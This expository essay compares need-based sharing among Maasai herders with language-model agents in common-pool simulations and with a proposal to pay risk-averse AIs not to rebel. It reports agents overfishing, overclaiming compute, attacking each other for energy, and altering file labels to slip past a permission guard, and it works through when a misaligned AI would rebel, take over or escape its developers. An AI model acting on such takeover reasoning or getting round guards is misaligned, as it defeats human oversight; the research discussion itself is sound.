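Anthropologists call such gifts need-based transfers. They create no debt, and it is improper even to mention payment. The Maasai also lend livestock through debt-based transfers, which they call *esile*, meaning "debt". The borrower must return an animal at least as valuable as the one received, and the debt passes to the borrower's heirs.

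Osotua reverses the order of claims under tolerated theft by giving the strongest claim to a herder whose cattle have died. Such a herder is poor and possibly weak, so a wealthy owner might have little to fear from refusing.

According to Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis (2021), in *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks*, many of these relationships begin as childhood friendships, and people often look for partners who live in different terrain as a form of insurance. The highlands have more water but also more livestock disease than the lowlands, so a disaster in one place may spare the other.

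### Herds in a simulation

In 2011, Aktipis, Cronk and de Aguiar built a computer model of two such partners, and Aktipis and colleagues extended it in 2016. Each household starts with 70 cattle and needs at least 64 to feed itself. Herds grow by about 3.4% a year, but each year every herd has a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that kills about 30% of it. A household that stays below 64 cattle for two years in a row drops out.

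Growth and disaster nearly cancel out on average, so survival depends heavily on when the losses come. Suppose two partner households each have 80 cattle after four good years. One then loses 30% of its herd and has 56 left, eight below the minimum of 64. Without help, the herd would grow to only about 58 by the following year and the household would drop out. Instead, it asks its partner for eight cattle. The partner has 16 above the minimum, so it gives eight and keeps 72, and both households carry on.

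If the same disaster had struck in the first year, the gift would not have been enough. The unlucky herd would have fallen from 70 animals to 49, and the partner could have spared only six. Need-based transfers can redistribute a surplus, but only after the partners have had time to build one up.

If the eight animals were a loan, the borrower would need around four years to repay it, because its herd of 64 cattle grows by about two a year. In that time, the borrower would have roughly a one-in-three chance of another disaster. Under the debt-based rule, the lender refuses a second request while the first loan is outstanding, but an osotua partner would help again as far as its surplus allowed.

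In the simulations, herds lasted longest with need-based transfers, followed by debt-based transfers, then no transfers. The advantage of need-based transfers was clearest when disasters struck a herd in 5% to 10% of years and killed 20% to 30% of it. The rule makes no difference in very mild conditions, where everyone survives, or in very harsh ones, where nobody does.

Aktipis and colleagues also measured how closely the fates of two partners were linked, using the correlation between how long their herds lasted. Zero means no link, and one means that the longer one herd lasts, the longer the other always does. Inequality is measured on the Gini scale, where zero means all households have equal wealth and one means a single household owns everything.

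| Transfers between partners | Correlation of survival times | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.01 | 0.576 |
| Debt-based | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| Need-based | 0.54 | 0.418 |

Gifts have this effect only if they go to those in need. The 2011 model included agents that asked as often as osotua partners did, but at random, and others that gave away a typical proportion of their herd whenever someone asked. Both did no better than agents that never exchanged anything, and sometimes did worse. Making agents generous might therefore achieve little unless their gifts also go to those below the threshold.

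The gifts also have to be dependable. When Aktipis and colleagues varied how often agents gave when asked and able, neither need-based nor debt-based transfers consistently beat having none unless agents gave at least 80% of the time. The best rule to follow also depends on the partner, and the researchers compare the choice to a Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best by making the same choice and one of the shared choices is better for both. Common knowledge of the osotua rules helps people reach the better outcome. A lone agent that adopted those rules among lenders could not count on its partners to follow them too.

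### When everyone loses cattle at once

A partner can help only if it has escaped the disaster. Campennì and colleagues tested this with networks of 30 to 100 households over 100 years, varying the probability that a disaster struck all the households at once. Households in need asked their wealthiest partner for help.

Survival fell as disasters became more synchronized, and so did the advantage of need-based over debt-based transfers. The researchers counted how often this advantage was at least 5% in networks of different sizes. The results below are for small-world networks, which have some ties that reach across the network.

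| Probability that a disaster strikes everyone | Share of cases with an advantage of 5% or more |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 12.5% |
| 0.7 or more | 0% |

At the high end, both rules did equally badly because, in a famine that leaves every herd below 64, the first osotua rule allows everyone to ask but the second allows nobody to give. The rules distribute a surplus without requiring anyone to go short so that another can have something. If the three agents that need three units each and have only six in total followed these rules, two would be fed and the third would get nothing, as happened under self-interest.

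In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, drought and epidemics struck the Maasai at the same time, in a period they call Emutai, roughly "the wiping out". Social relations broke down and sections of the Maasai went to war with each other. An ethnographer who lived among the Ik of Uganda during a severe famine in the 1960s saw so little sharing, even between close relatives, that he attributed it to their culture. Later researchers found that the Ik value sharing and routinely help people in need when they can. The Ik had the same norms during the famine, but they shared very little when they had no surplus.

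Debt is also useful when needs are predictable. Ranchers in the American Southwest keep track of favours when they help each other with branding or round-ups, which come every year. But they help with injuries, illnesses and deaths without expecting any repayment except similar help if they ever need it.

### Refusing help and asking for too much

A partner can cheat under the osotua rules by being stingy, which means refusing to give when it could, or greedy, which means asking when it has no need. *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* (Lightner, Pisor and Hagen, 2023) added both kinds of cheating to the herd model and enlarged the groups to as many as 16 households. Each household asked one randomly chosen member of its group for help. The study varied how often households refused and how often they made greedy requests, and counted how many herds survived for 50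 years.

Survival always fell steadily as refusals became more common, and in the larger groups it soon approached about 25%, the survival rate when nobody helps anybody. Greedy requests did little or no harm, even when every household above the threshold made one every year. Larger groups raised survival as long as members gave when asked, so refusals reduced survival more in large groups than in small ones.

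Greedy requests do little harm in this model because the cattle stay in the group. Suppose two households have 80 cattle each, and one asks for 16 of the other's without needing them. They now have 96 and 64, so the partner has less protection of its own for a while. If disaster then takes 30% of the smaller herd, the poorer household is 19 short of what it needs, but it can ask the greedy one, which can easily send that many back. If the greedy household refused, the poorer one would drop out.

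The result depends on households also asking when they are in need. Lightner and colleagues simulated groups in which households made greedy requests but did not ask when in need, and these groups had lower survival than any others. All members of a group followed the same strategy, so the model cannot show how one greedy household would fare among honest ones, or whether its habits would spread. Greedy requests were also no larger than typical genuine ones, so households that demanded everything their partners could spare might do more damage.

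To see how people treat such requests, the researchers asked 218 Maasai in northern Tanzania to imagine that they owned 20 cows and an osotua partner asked for some. They told 116 participants that the partner had suffered a drought, and the other 102 that he wanted cattle to pay the bridewealth for a second wife. The second request counts as greedy in the model because the partner's survival is not at stake.

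| Reason for the request | Average cows given | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | 2.8 | 3 |
| Bridewealth | 2.4 | 2 |

Only one of the 218 refused to give anything. The difference between the two requests was 0.42 cows, with a standard error of 0.21, so need seems to matter, but perhaps not much. People may also give away imaginary cows, as these were, more freely than real ones. Still, the answers fit the model well, because giving when in doubt makes sense if a wrongful refusal can ruin a partner and a wrongful gift loses the giver a cow or two.

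The Mukogodo Maasai of Kenya are less lenient. Cronk found that they considered a request without need "unthinkable". Lightner and colleagues suggest that their exceptional poverty may be why they take need more seriously. Feigning poverty would also be difficult, because among 183 Mukogodo herders, the number of animals in a herd was almost perfectly correlated with the number its keeper owned. Software agents could hide their resources much more easily.

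### What a set point supplies

An agent with a set point follows half of the osotua code without instruction, since it asks for no more than it needs. But in the herd model, this restraint helps very little, because unneeded requests do hardly any harm. The herds survive because others answer requests. To answer them, an agent needs a further motive, such as the coupling in the capuchin-inspired agents, a rule, or enough foresight to see that a partner saved today may be useful later. The Maasai have a similar saying, which Lightner and colleagues translate as "whatever cow I give in osotua will someday come back".

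A poorly chosen set point could remove the surplus that sharing depends on. Suppose each agent has a set point of 64 for the size of its herd. It would give any excess to anyone who asked, or let it wander off. After a few years without a disaster, every agent would have 64 cattle, and none would have an animal to spare when a disaster came. If the set point applied only to what the agent ate, the agent could keep a large herd as a reserve, but it would then have a reason to refuse requests. Herders keep more than they need and give some away when asked, a combination that neither kind of set point produces by itself.

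The herd model probably understates the benefit of wanting only a modest herd, because its herds grow at the same rate however many cattle the neighbours keep, as if each household had its own unlimited pasture. On shared grazing land, a household that accumulated cattle would leave less grass for everyone else, which would do the group some harm even if the household gave generously when asked.

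## Language-model agents drawing on a common pool

Researchers have used text-based simulations to study how language models manage shared pastures, lakes and computing power. Each agent in these simulations decides how much to take.

Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave at the end of the month doubles, up to that limit. If each catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month. If one fisher catches 20 instead, only 40 tons remain, and they grow back to 80. To refill the lake, the group then has to leave 50 of the 80, so each fisher can catch only 6. Over the two months, the greedy fisher gets 26 tons instead of 20, but the other four get 16 each and the group's total catch falls by 10 tons. All five face the same temptation, and if they all catch 20 tons, the lake is empty after one month.

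Fishers who each needed 7 tons and wanted no more would avoid this problem even if they didn't care about one another. The five of them would take 35 tons, and the remaining 65 would be more than enough to refill the lake.

### GovSim and the models of 2024

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns this lake into a benchmark called GovSim, which applies the same arithmetic to a pasture that shepherds share and a river that factories pollute. Agents choose their harvests in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. A run lasts up to twelve months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 units. GovSim measures how long the resource lasts, how much the agents harvest, how evenly they divide it and how often one of them takes more than the resource can replace.

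According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim without the discussions, the agents are prompted to act as maximizers, each harvesting as much as it can over the long run. That goal gives them good reason to protect the lake, but most models of the time failed to protect it. The smaller ones typically exhausted the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, and its groups lasted the full year in 53.3% of runs.

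Poor foresight seems to explain this better than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a sustainable harvest with no group to compete against, even the best managed it at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer. In another experiment, they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Runs then lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues describe this as a form of moral reasoning, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also included the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate it.

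*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found the same pattern in GPT-4o-mini, the model that scored 11.35 in Food Sharing. Its groups lasted only one month by default, but with the added sentence they did about as well as those of DeepSeek-V3, the best of the newly tested models. So a model can look cooperative in one environment and greedy in another.

### Fishers that need seven units

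Later work has changed the rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), for example, adds leaders, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. The most useful change for studying satiable needs is in Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), where each of the five fishers needs seven units a round. An agent that falls short and can't cover the gap from savings drops out for good.

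A full lake can supply 50 units a round and the group needs only 35, so agents that treated seven units as a set point would all survive. Rehm ran eight models five times each. The lake lasted twelve rounds with nobody starving in only 52.5% of the runs. Four of the models illustrate how differently they behaved:

| Model | Runs in which nobody starved and the lake lasted | Total catch, as a share of the sustainable maximum | Average number of agents left after 12 rounds |
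|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 70.0% | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 92.2% | 3.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 58.8% | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21.8% | 0 |

GPT-5.4 Mini's agents all caught the same amount, and their total is exactly what five agents catch if each takes seven units every round. Haiku's agents emptied the lake in less than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's groups never overfished, so the lake was full at the start of every round, but more than three of the five agents typically dropped out because they caught too little. Like the random agent in Food Sustainability, these groups left plenty behind without being considerate.

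Rehm also let groups write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of successful runs rose from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With laws, groups of Qwen 3.5 122B agents succeeded every time. However, instead of stopping at seven units per round, each agent caught about ten, close to the most the lake could sustain.

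### Four tasks and 100 units of computing power

In Rehm's lake, an agent's need, its goal and its ability to plan all affect the catch. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, separated some of these influences by keeping the needs the same while changing the agents' instructions and the rules. Of the study's 5,280 episodes, 960 concern a shared resource, and the rest test whether an agent hands a restricted file to an outside specialist.

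In each of these 960 episodes, four agents share 100 units of computing power. Each has a task that needs a certain amount, and every agent sees the needs and values of all four tasks. Each agent submits one request. If the requests total more than 100, every agent gets the same fraction of what it asked for. There is only one round, so the agents have no stock to preserve.

The instructions tell the agents to maximize either the payoff of the party they work for or the total welfare of the system. Abdullah X combined these two objectives with five rules:

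- **No cap** lets agents request any amount.
- **Hidden cap** limits requests to 30 units without showing the agents that number.
- **Visible cap** sets the same limit and shows it.
- **Visible cap with a norm** also tells agents that 30 is only an upper limit and that they should ask for no more than their task needs.
- **Congestion pricing** makes computing power more expensive when demand is high.

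Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4 and DeepSeek V3.2) faced 24 sets of tasks under every combination.

Overclaiming, or asking for more than the task needs, can waste computing power even when there is enough for everyone. Suppose four agents share 100 units, and three of their tasks need 20 units each while the fourth needs 40. If the agents request only what they need, every task gets enough. If all four ask for 100, each gets 25, so three agents have 5 units each that they cannot use and the fourth is 15 short.

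When GPT-4.1 Mini's agents were out for their own payoff, they did not overclaim even without a cap, and the group reached an efficiency of 0.997, where 1 is the best possible. Under the instruction to maximize total welfare, the results were worse:

| Rule, with total welfare as the objective | Efficiency | Overclaim ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 | 0.639 |
| Hidden cap | 0.958 | 0.022 |
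| Visible cap | 0.903 | 0.071 |
| Visible cap with a norm | 0.930 | 0 |
| Congestion pricing | 0.968 | 0.036 |

The agents' written reasoning suggests an explanation. Some argued that a duty to the whole system justified asking for enough to meet its wider demand, even though their own task needed less. But they could not pass the extra units on, so they could help the others only by asking for less. In the feeding experiments, concern for a partner helped because the Possessor could hand over food.

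All four rules reduced overclaiming. The hidden cap worked better than its mechanics alone would suggest, since an agent that needs 15 units can still ask for 30. Perhaps the agents asked for less because they knew there was some limit. Showing them the number weakened the effect, and the other models' results help explain why. Across all four models, Abdullah X counted how many agents with a need below 30 requested exactly 30:

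| Objective | Hidden cap | Visible cap | Visible cap with a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
| Total welfare | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

A few agents apparently treated the ceiling as optional. The norm, which resembles the osotua rule of asking only for what one needs, stopped this. It also eliminated GPT-4.1 Mini's overclaiming, but efficiency stayed lower than under the hidden cap, possibly because some agents then asked for too little. But a cap also holds back a task that needs 40 units, even when the other agents leave some unused.

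Abdullah X noticed GPT-4.1 Mini's overclaiming only after the planned analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a further study. The result comes from one fairly old, small model, and stronger models may well avoid requesting everyone's share because doing so helps nobody.

### A need as information and as a motive

GPT-4.1 Mini's agents were told how much they needed under both objectives, but asked for the right amount under only one. Qwen's fishers likewise needed seven units and took ten. What an agent does with a need stated in its prompt depends on its objective. A homeostatic agent's objective includes the set point, whereas stating in a prompt that a task needs 20 units leaves open whether a twenty-first would be harmful, useless or worth having for someone else's sake.

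The self-interested agents come closer to having satiable objectives, assuming their payoff stopped rising once their task had enough of the resource. In that case, they had nothing to gain by requesting more than enough, and they did not do so, as the argument for satiable agents predicts.

That prediction applies only when there is enough for everyone. Suppose four agents share 100 units in proportion to their requests, and each has a task that needs 30. If all four request 30, each gets 25. If one requests 39 instead, it gets 30.2, enough for its task, and the others get 23.3 each. A satiable agent therefore gains by exaggerating in a shortage, but only until it gets what its task needs.

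A better rule can remove this incentive by giving each agent what it asks for, up to a common ceiling set so that the total comes to 100. If the needs are 10, 30, 40 and 40, the ceiling is 30 and the agents get 10, 30, 30 and 30. An agent that needs 40 cannot get more by asking for 80, and no agent gains by asking for less than it needs. The rule works well with satiable preferences because an agent with a small need leaves the rest of its share to others. If all four agents were maximizers, they would ask for as much as they could and get 25 each, whatever their tasks needed.

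### When needs exceed the supply

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents with their own batteries share an energy reserve, and none can request more than it needs that night. The prompt tells each agent to keep its own electricity running for as long as the simulation lasts. It also warns that drawing the reserve down heavily will reduce its capacity for everyone.

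Together, the agents need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the reserve each night. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, and the researchers varied this peak rate. The table shows how far the reserve fell below the half-full level on average, as a proportion of that level. A zero means the reserve never fell below half full.

| Peak refill per day | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
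|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

Limited demand was enough to protect the reserve as long as the refill could cover the agents' needs. At the lowest refill rate, the reserve was nearly emptied in 29 of 30 runs. The agents could have prevented this by drawing about 1.8 kWh less per night in total. That is just under half a kWh each, a small part of the 3 kWh of demand that each agent could switch off.

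Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested agents with a reasonable concern for their own future supply would preserve the reserve, even if they did not care about each other. The language models behaved more like impatient agents. Asking for more reasoning improved Gemini's figure from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not help GPT or Grok. The agents could not talk or see what the others had drawn, so poor planning or a failure to coordinate could explain their behavior.

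Rehm's agents could talk, but they also struggled with scarcity. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. No run without laws avoided starvation, and only one of 40 runs with laws did. The agents often proposed removing members to reduce demand, then voted the proposals down.

In another set of 40 runs, Rehm gave each group a treasury of 100 units, which paid out only if the agents passed a law to distribute it. The treasury could cover the shrunken lake's shortfall of seven units per round, which would total 84 units over all twelve rounds. Most groups failed to get the treasury's units to members who would otherwise starve. Eleven runs avoided starvation, ten of them with all five agents still in the group, but five of the eight models never avoided starvation in any run.

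### Agents whose energy runs down

In these experiments, each agent needs a fixed amount per round. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language models a need more like hunger. Their agents live on a grid and lose one unit of energy per step if they stay still, or two if they move. Reaching a food source restores 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy with others, or kill them and take it. The prompt describes these rules but gives the agents no goal.

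In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash attacked in half of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The other four models never attacked and hardly ever shared. The percentages suggest only six trials per model, but the contrast between GPT-4o and Haiku is too large to dismiss. Under the squared-error reward, agents compete harder as they become hungrier. Some of these models fit that pattern, but Haiku did the reverse.

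Masumori and Ikegami see evidence that models pick up a survival instinct from human writing. But when they added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. The original prompt lists killing as a way to get energy, which may have led to some attacks. The agents may have been continuing a familiar kind of story as much as responding to a need for energy.

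Behaviour when energy is plentiful is more relevant to satiable needs. Once the GPT-4.1-mini agents had ample energy and the population had reached its limit of 60, they mostly stayed where they were, but they rarely shared. The GPT-4o agents kept exploring and often shared, but sometimes attacked. In these two models, staying put when energy was ample did not coincide with frequent sharing.

Energy in this world has a lower limit but no set point, because an agent with 343 units is no worse off than one with 50. An agent can also spend 150 units on producing offspring, so it can use almost any surplus until the population reaches its limit. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) comes closer to homeostasis. It calculates hunger and fatigue with formulas in which unmet needs build up over time and suitable actions relieve them. The goal is to make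 simulated people behave realistically, but researchers could place similar agents around GovSim's lake. The language model would still read its hunger as a number, and researchers would probably have to train it to reduce that number for hunger to become a motive.

### Better rules or better objectives

Researchers disagree about whether cooperation among AI agents depends more on rules or on the agents' goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* supports the case for rules. It reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas when nothing in the environment supports cooperation, and that stronger reasoning does not solve the problem. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 once agents could cut ties with defectors.

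Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that rules cannot do all the work. A rule can respond only to facts that someone can check. Suppose that each day one of four tasks needs 40 units and the others need 20, and nobody can verify which is which. Self-interested maximizers would all claim to have the large task, so the rule could do no better than give them 25 each. Huang and colleagues prove that some welfare is lost whenever rules are too coarse in a certain sense, and that agents with enough concern for the group can avoid the loss. Each such agent maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. (A λ of 1 gives a partner's payoff half the weight of the agent's own, as in the feeding experiments.)

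The proof shows less than it may seem to, because it assumes that in some situations no available rule makes the best outcome stable among self-interested agents, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. Whether real rules are that limited is an empirical question, and Huang and colleagues accept that the result fails where contracts can cover everything relevant.

They also tested the idea in GovSim, where prosocial agents harvested more in total and preserved the resource better than selfish ones under every type of contract. Similarly, in earlier work by Piatti and colleagues, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3% when an agent that pursued only its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents.

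According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Huang and colleagues prompted their prosocial agents to maximize the group's welfare. A similar instruction from Abdullah X made GPT-4.1 Mini's requests worse. The difference may be that in GovSim, concern for the group clearly calls for taking less, whereas in a single round of requests an agent can mistake a large claim for a helpful one.

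Satiable objectives offer a third possibility. In the example with one large task and three small ones, agents that wanted only what they needed would report their needs truthfully and get the right amounts, even without concern for the group or a rule that could check their claims. This works because the needs add up to 100. In a shortage, the same agents would need a rule that did not reward exaggeration, or some reason to hold back.

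For a single pool with enough for everyone, a designer may not need satiable objectives. A norm or a price removed most of GPT-4.1 Mini's overclaiming, and both are much easier to introduce than a new training objective. Abdullah X's experiments with restricted files suggest that external limits can fail when they leave a way around them. With a detailed written rule, agents never tried to pass a file on improperly in 384 episodes. With a guard that checked the file's original permissions, they tried in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them each time. A weaker guard that checked only the file's current label let 22 violations through after agents altered the file in ways that changed the label. A cap on computing power could fail similarly if agents found a source it did not cover, whereas an agent whose objective called for no more than 20 units would have no reason to look for one.

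## Taking a sure share instead of fighting for everything

A cap or a price restrains an agent only while the agent can't get around it. An agent strong enough to seize the whole supply may hold back only if it is offered a guaranteed share that it prefers to fighting. If its utility flattens as its share grows, a smaller guaranteed share is enough, because fighting is a gamble and the agent would gain little extra from winning a very large share.

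### The range of acceptable deals

Suppose two agents claim the same ten units of food. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning all ten, and the loser gets nothing. An agent that gains one point per unit expects five points from the fight, so it accepts no less than five units. An agent whose utility is the square root of the food it gets expects half of √10, or 1.58. It gets the same utility from 2.5 units for certain, so it accepts as little as a quarter of the food.

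| Agent | Least it accepts instead of fighting | Possible shares against an agent of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer, one point per unit | 5 | 5 only |
| Maximizer with square-root utility | 2.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| Satiable, one point per unit up to three | 1.5 | 1.5 to 8.5 |
| Homeostatic, target of three | 0.88 | 0.88 to 9.12 |

Ten units are enough for both sides, so three would be a harder test for the last two kinds of agent. A homeostatic agent that goes from nothing to three units gains 9 points, so an even chance of winning all three is worth 4.5 to it, while a guaranteed half is worth 6.75. Two such agents therefore prefer sharing to fighting, although neither cares about the other and sharing leaves both below their targets. The other satiable agent values every unit equally up to its target, so for it an even split is no better than a fight. The homeostatic agent prefers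 to share because each additional unit is worth less to it as it nears its target, which also gets it worse terms when it bargains with a maximizer.

A stronger agent can still demand a larger share. If one of two square-root agents has a 90% chance of winning the ten units, it accepts no less than 8.1, which leaves at most 1.9 for the other. An agent that is certain to win has no reason to share.

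The political scientist James Fearon made a well-known version of this argument in 1995 to explain why states go to war. Fighting does damage, so there should be settlements that both sides prefer to it. If a fight destroyed two of the ten units, even two agents that value every unit equally would prefer any split that gave each of them between four and six. Risk aversion widens that range. Fearon attributed many wars to states that misrepresent their strength or cannot commit to keeping a deal.

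Salamon applied similar reasoning to AI in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, an early talk based mostly on Carl Shulman's work. The talk described AIs that want copies of a certain genome, up to a limit. If a trillionth of the universe has room for all the copies, such an AI prefers getting that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of getting everything, but it takes the gamble if the copies would fill the universe.

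### A salary for an AI that might rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, develops the idea for AIs that end up with goals their developers did not intend. Such an AI may see rebellion as its only chance of pursuing those goals. Forethought suggests paying AIs to cooperate and letting them spend the money, subject to some vetting, on whatever they want. Developers would also train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that small payments are enough. The running example is an AI with the utility function

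u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. Utility is 0 at $0, 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $394. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, however rich the AI becomes.

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would be left with nothing if it failed. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.5. Its developers offer x dollars for cooperation, but the AI sees only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

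0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This simplifies to e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. An offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future pay by 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

Other agents would be far more expensive:

| Utility function | Offer needed if payment is 51% likely | Offer needed if payment is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98% of the universe | 50% of the universe |
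| Square root | 96% of the universe | 25% of the universe |
| Forethought's example | $393 | $69 |

An agent prefers a sure share to fighting for everything mainly because its utility has a ceiling. A square-root utility curve also flattens, but it has no ceiling, so a large enough prize can still justify almost any gamble.

The number 0.01 sets how risk-averse the AI is. At 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. At 0.000001, the necessary offer rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be worthwhile for a very capable AI.

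### When no payment is enough

In general, if p is the AI's estimate of the chance that it will be paid and q is its estimate of the chance that rebellion succeeds, the offer has to exceed 100 × ln(p / (p − q)) dollars.

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 90% | 89% | $450 |
| 90% | 90% or more | No offer is enough |

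The price stays low until the AI's chance of winning nearly equals its chance of being paid, and beyond that point offering more money does not help. An AI that is 99% sure of winning needs to be more than 99% sure of being paid. Salamon had pointed out the same limit, noting that humans do not need a deal with an AI much weaker than themselves and cannot get one from an AI that trusts its own strength more than their promises.

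Forethought accepts that the most powerful AIs may rebel anyway. It proposes making deals with earlier AIs, which have to consider that an apparent opportunity may be a test or that someone is watching. Developers could pay these AIs to reveal their real goals and help align their successors. Some critics expect governments to take over AI companies and pay less reliably. The sums are small enough for a company to pay on its own and build a record of paying, but a new owner might not continue the payments.

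### Many copies and rival offers

A developer may run a million copies of the same AI. Paying one copy 10 cents a day is enough if each values the others' money as much as its own, but if each cares only about its own pay, the developer has to pay them all, which costs $100,000 a day in total. Forethought recommends paying every copy, because this works in both cases and costs about 0.1% of what leading AI companies charge for their models' output.

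Outsiders could also try to hire the AI, but Forethought argues that they would struggle, because the AI would suspect a test and have less reason to trust them. If the AI sees a 51% chance of the developer paying it $394 and at most a 50% chance of an outsider keeping their promise, it turns the outsider down even if they offer the whole universe.

The same preference for reliable offers would hurt a developer that the AI trusted less than a rival. If the AI gave the rival a 60% chance of paying, the rival could outbid the developer's $394 with about $180. Raising the developer's offer would hardly help, because the rival would need only about $190 to beat even an unlimited offer.

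### Always wanting another dollar

Forethought's AI, like the earlier agent with a ceiling on its utility, is nearly satiable. It always prefers another dollar, whereas a homeostatic agent above its set point would refuse one. Forethought concedes that an AI that doesn't want to acquire resources might be safer, but expects that it would be hard to train because resources help with almost any goal.

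This AI takes the same gambles however rich it is, a property called constant absolute risk aversion. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing is worth $38 to it whether it has nothing or a million dollars. The same coin flip is worth $25 to a square-root agent that has nothing and almost $50 to one that has a million, so wealth makes a square-root agent more willing to take risks.

Forethought also suggests training AIs to work as hard for a dollar when they are rich as when they are poor. This is compatible with the utility function, which describes choices between gambles, not how much effort a dollar is worth. But an agent with diminishing returns usually leaves resources for others because the next unit isn't worth the effort. An AI trained to work equally hard for a dollar however rich it is would accept a salary instead of rebelling, yet still take any surplus it could safely get.

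### The fear of losses

The utility function has an upper limit but no lower limit. If wealth falls to −$2,000, utility falls to about −485 million. The squared-error penalty can also grow without limit, but for a shortage of 2,000 units it is only 4 million.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI that likes blue paperclips, valuing each as it would a dollar, and hates red ones. The AI would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought argues that even this AI could prefer cooperating to seizing control to prevent disasters, because it cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it, and being paid lets it soften one. Suppose there is a 20% risk of disaster, which a successful rebellion would remove. A rebellion has a 50% chance of success, so attempting one cuts the risk to 10%. If the AI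 cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but in cases that make up 10.2 of those 20 percentage points, the AI has been paid and can make the outcome slightly less bad. That leaves a 9.8% risk of an unsoftened disaster, compared with 10% if it rebels, so it narrowly prefers to cooperate.

The reply does not cover every case. If an instruction multiplied a tiny risk of disaster by 1,000, the AI would obey only if it was more than 99.9% sure of having its pay when disaster struck. Forethought also considers an AI that values only human welfare but tries to wipe out humanity to rule out a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization.

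Critics have asked whether outsiders could threaten the AI instead of paying it, for example with the destruction of its data centre. Defenders answer that developers can also take away its money, and can see more clearly what it is doing. But then the developers are a lasting danger to the AI's savings, and it may prefer to escape and guard the money itself. Defenders reply that the AI cares mainly about its next $400 or so, which at $10 a day it will probably earn long before its developers let it down. This seems less convincing for an AI with savings, because losing $2,000 would matter far more to it than any possible gain. Pay that it had to spend quickly would leave it with less to protect.

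### Would failed rebellions be more useful?

One critic suggested that humanity might be better off with AIs willing to take risks. Such AIs might rebel while they were still weak, whereas cautious ones might wait until they were strong enough to win. A failed rebellion would persuade people of the danger better than a deal in a laboratory could.

Defenders reply that an AI would rebel only if it saw some chance of success, so waiting for an attempt means risking that it succeeds. People might also dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction. A risk-averse AI could provide evidence more safely, because anyone with access could give it money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it did. The critic still thought a failed takeover would be more convincing, but agreed that risk-averse AIs would probably be better than risk-neutral ones.

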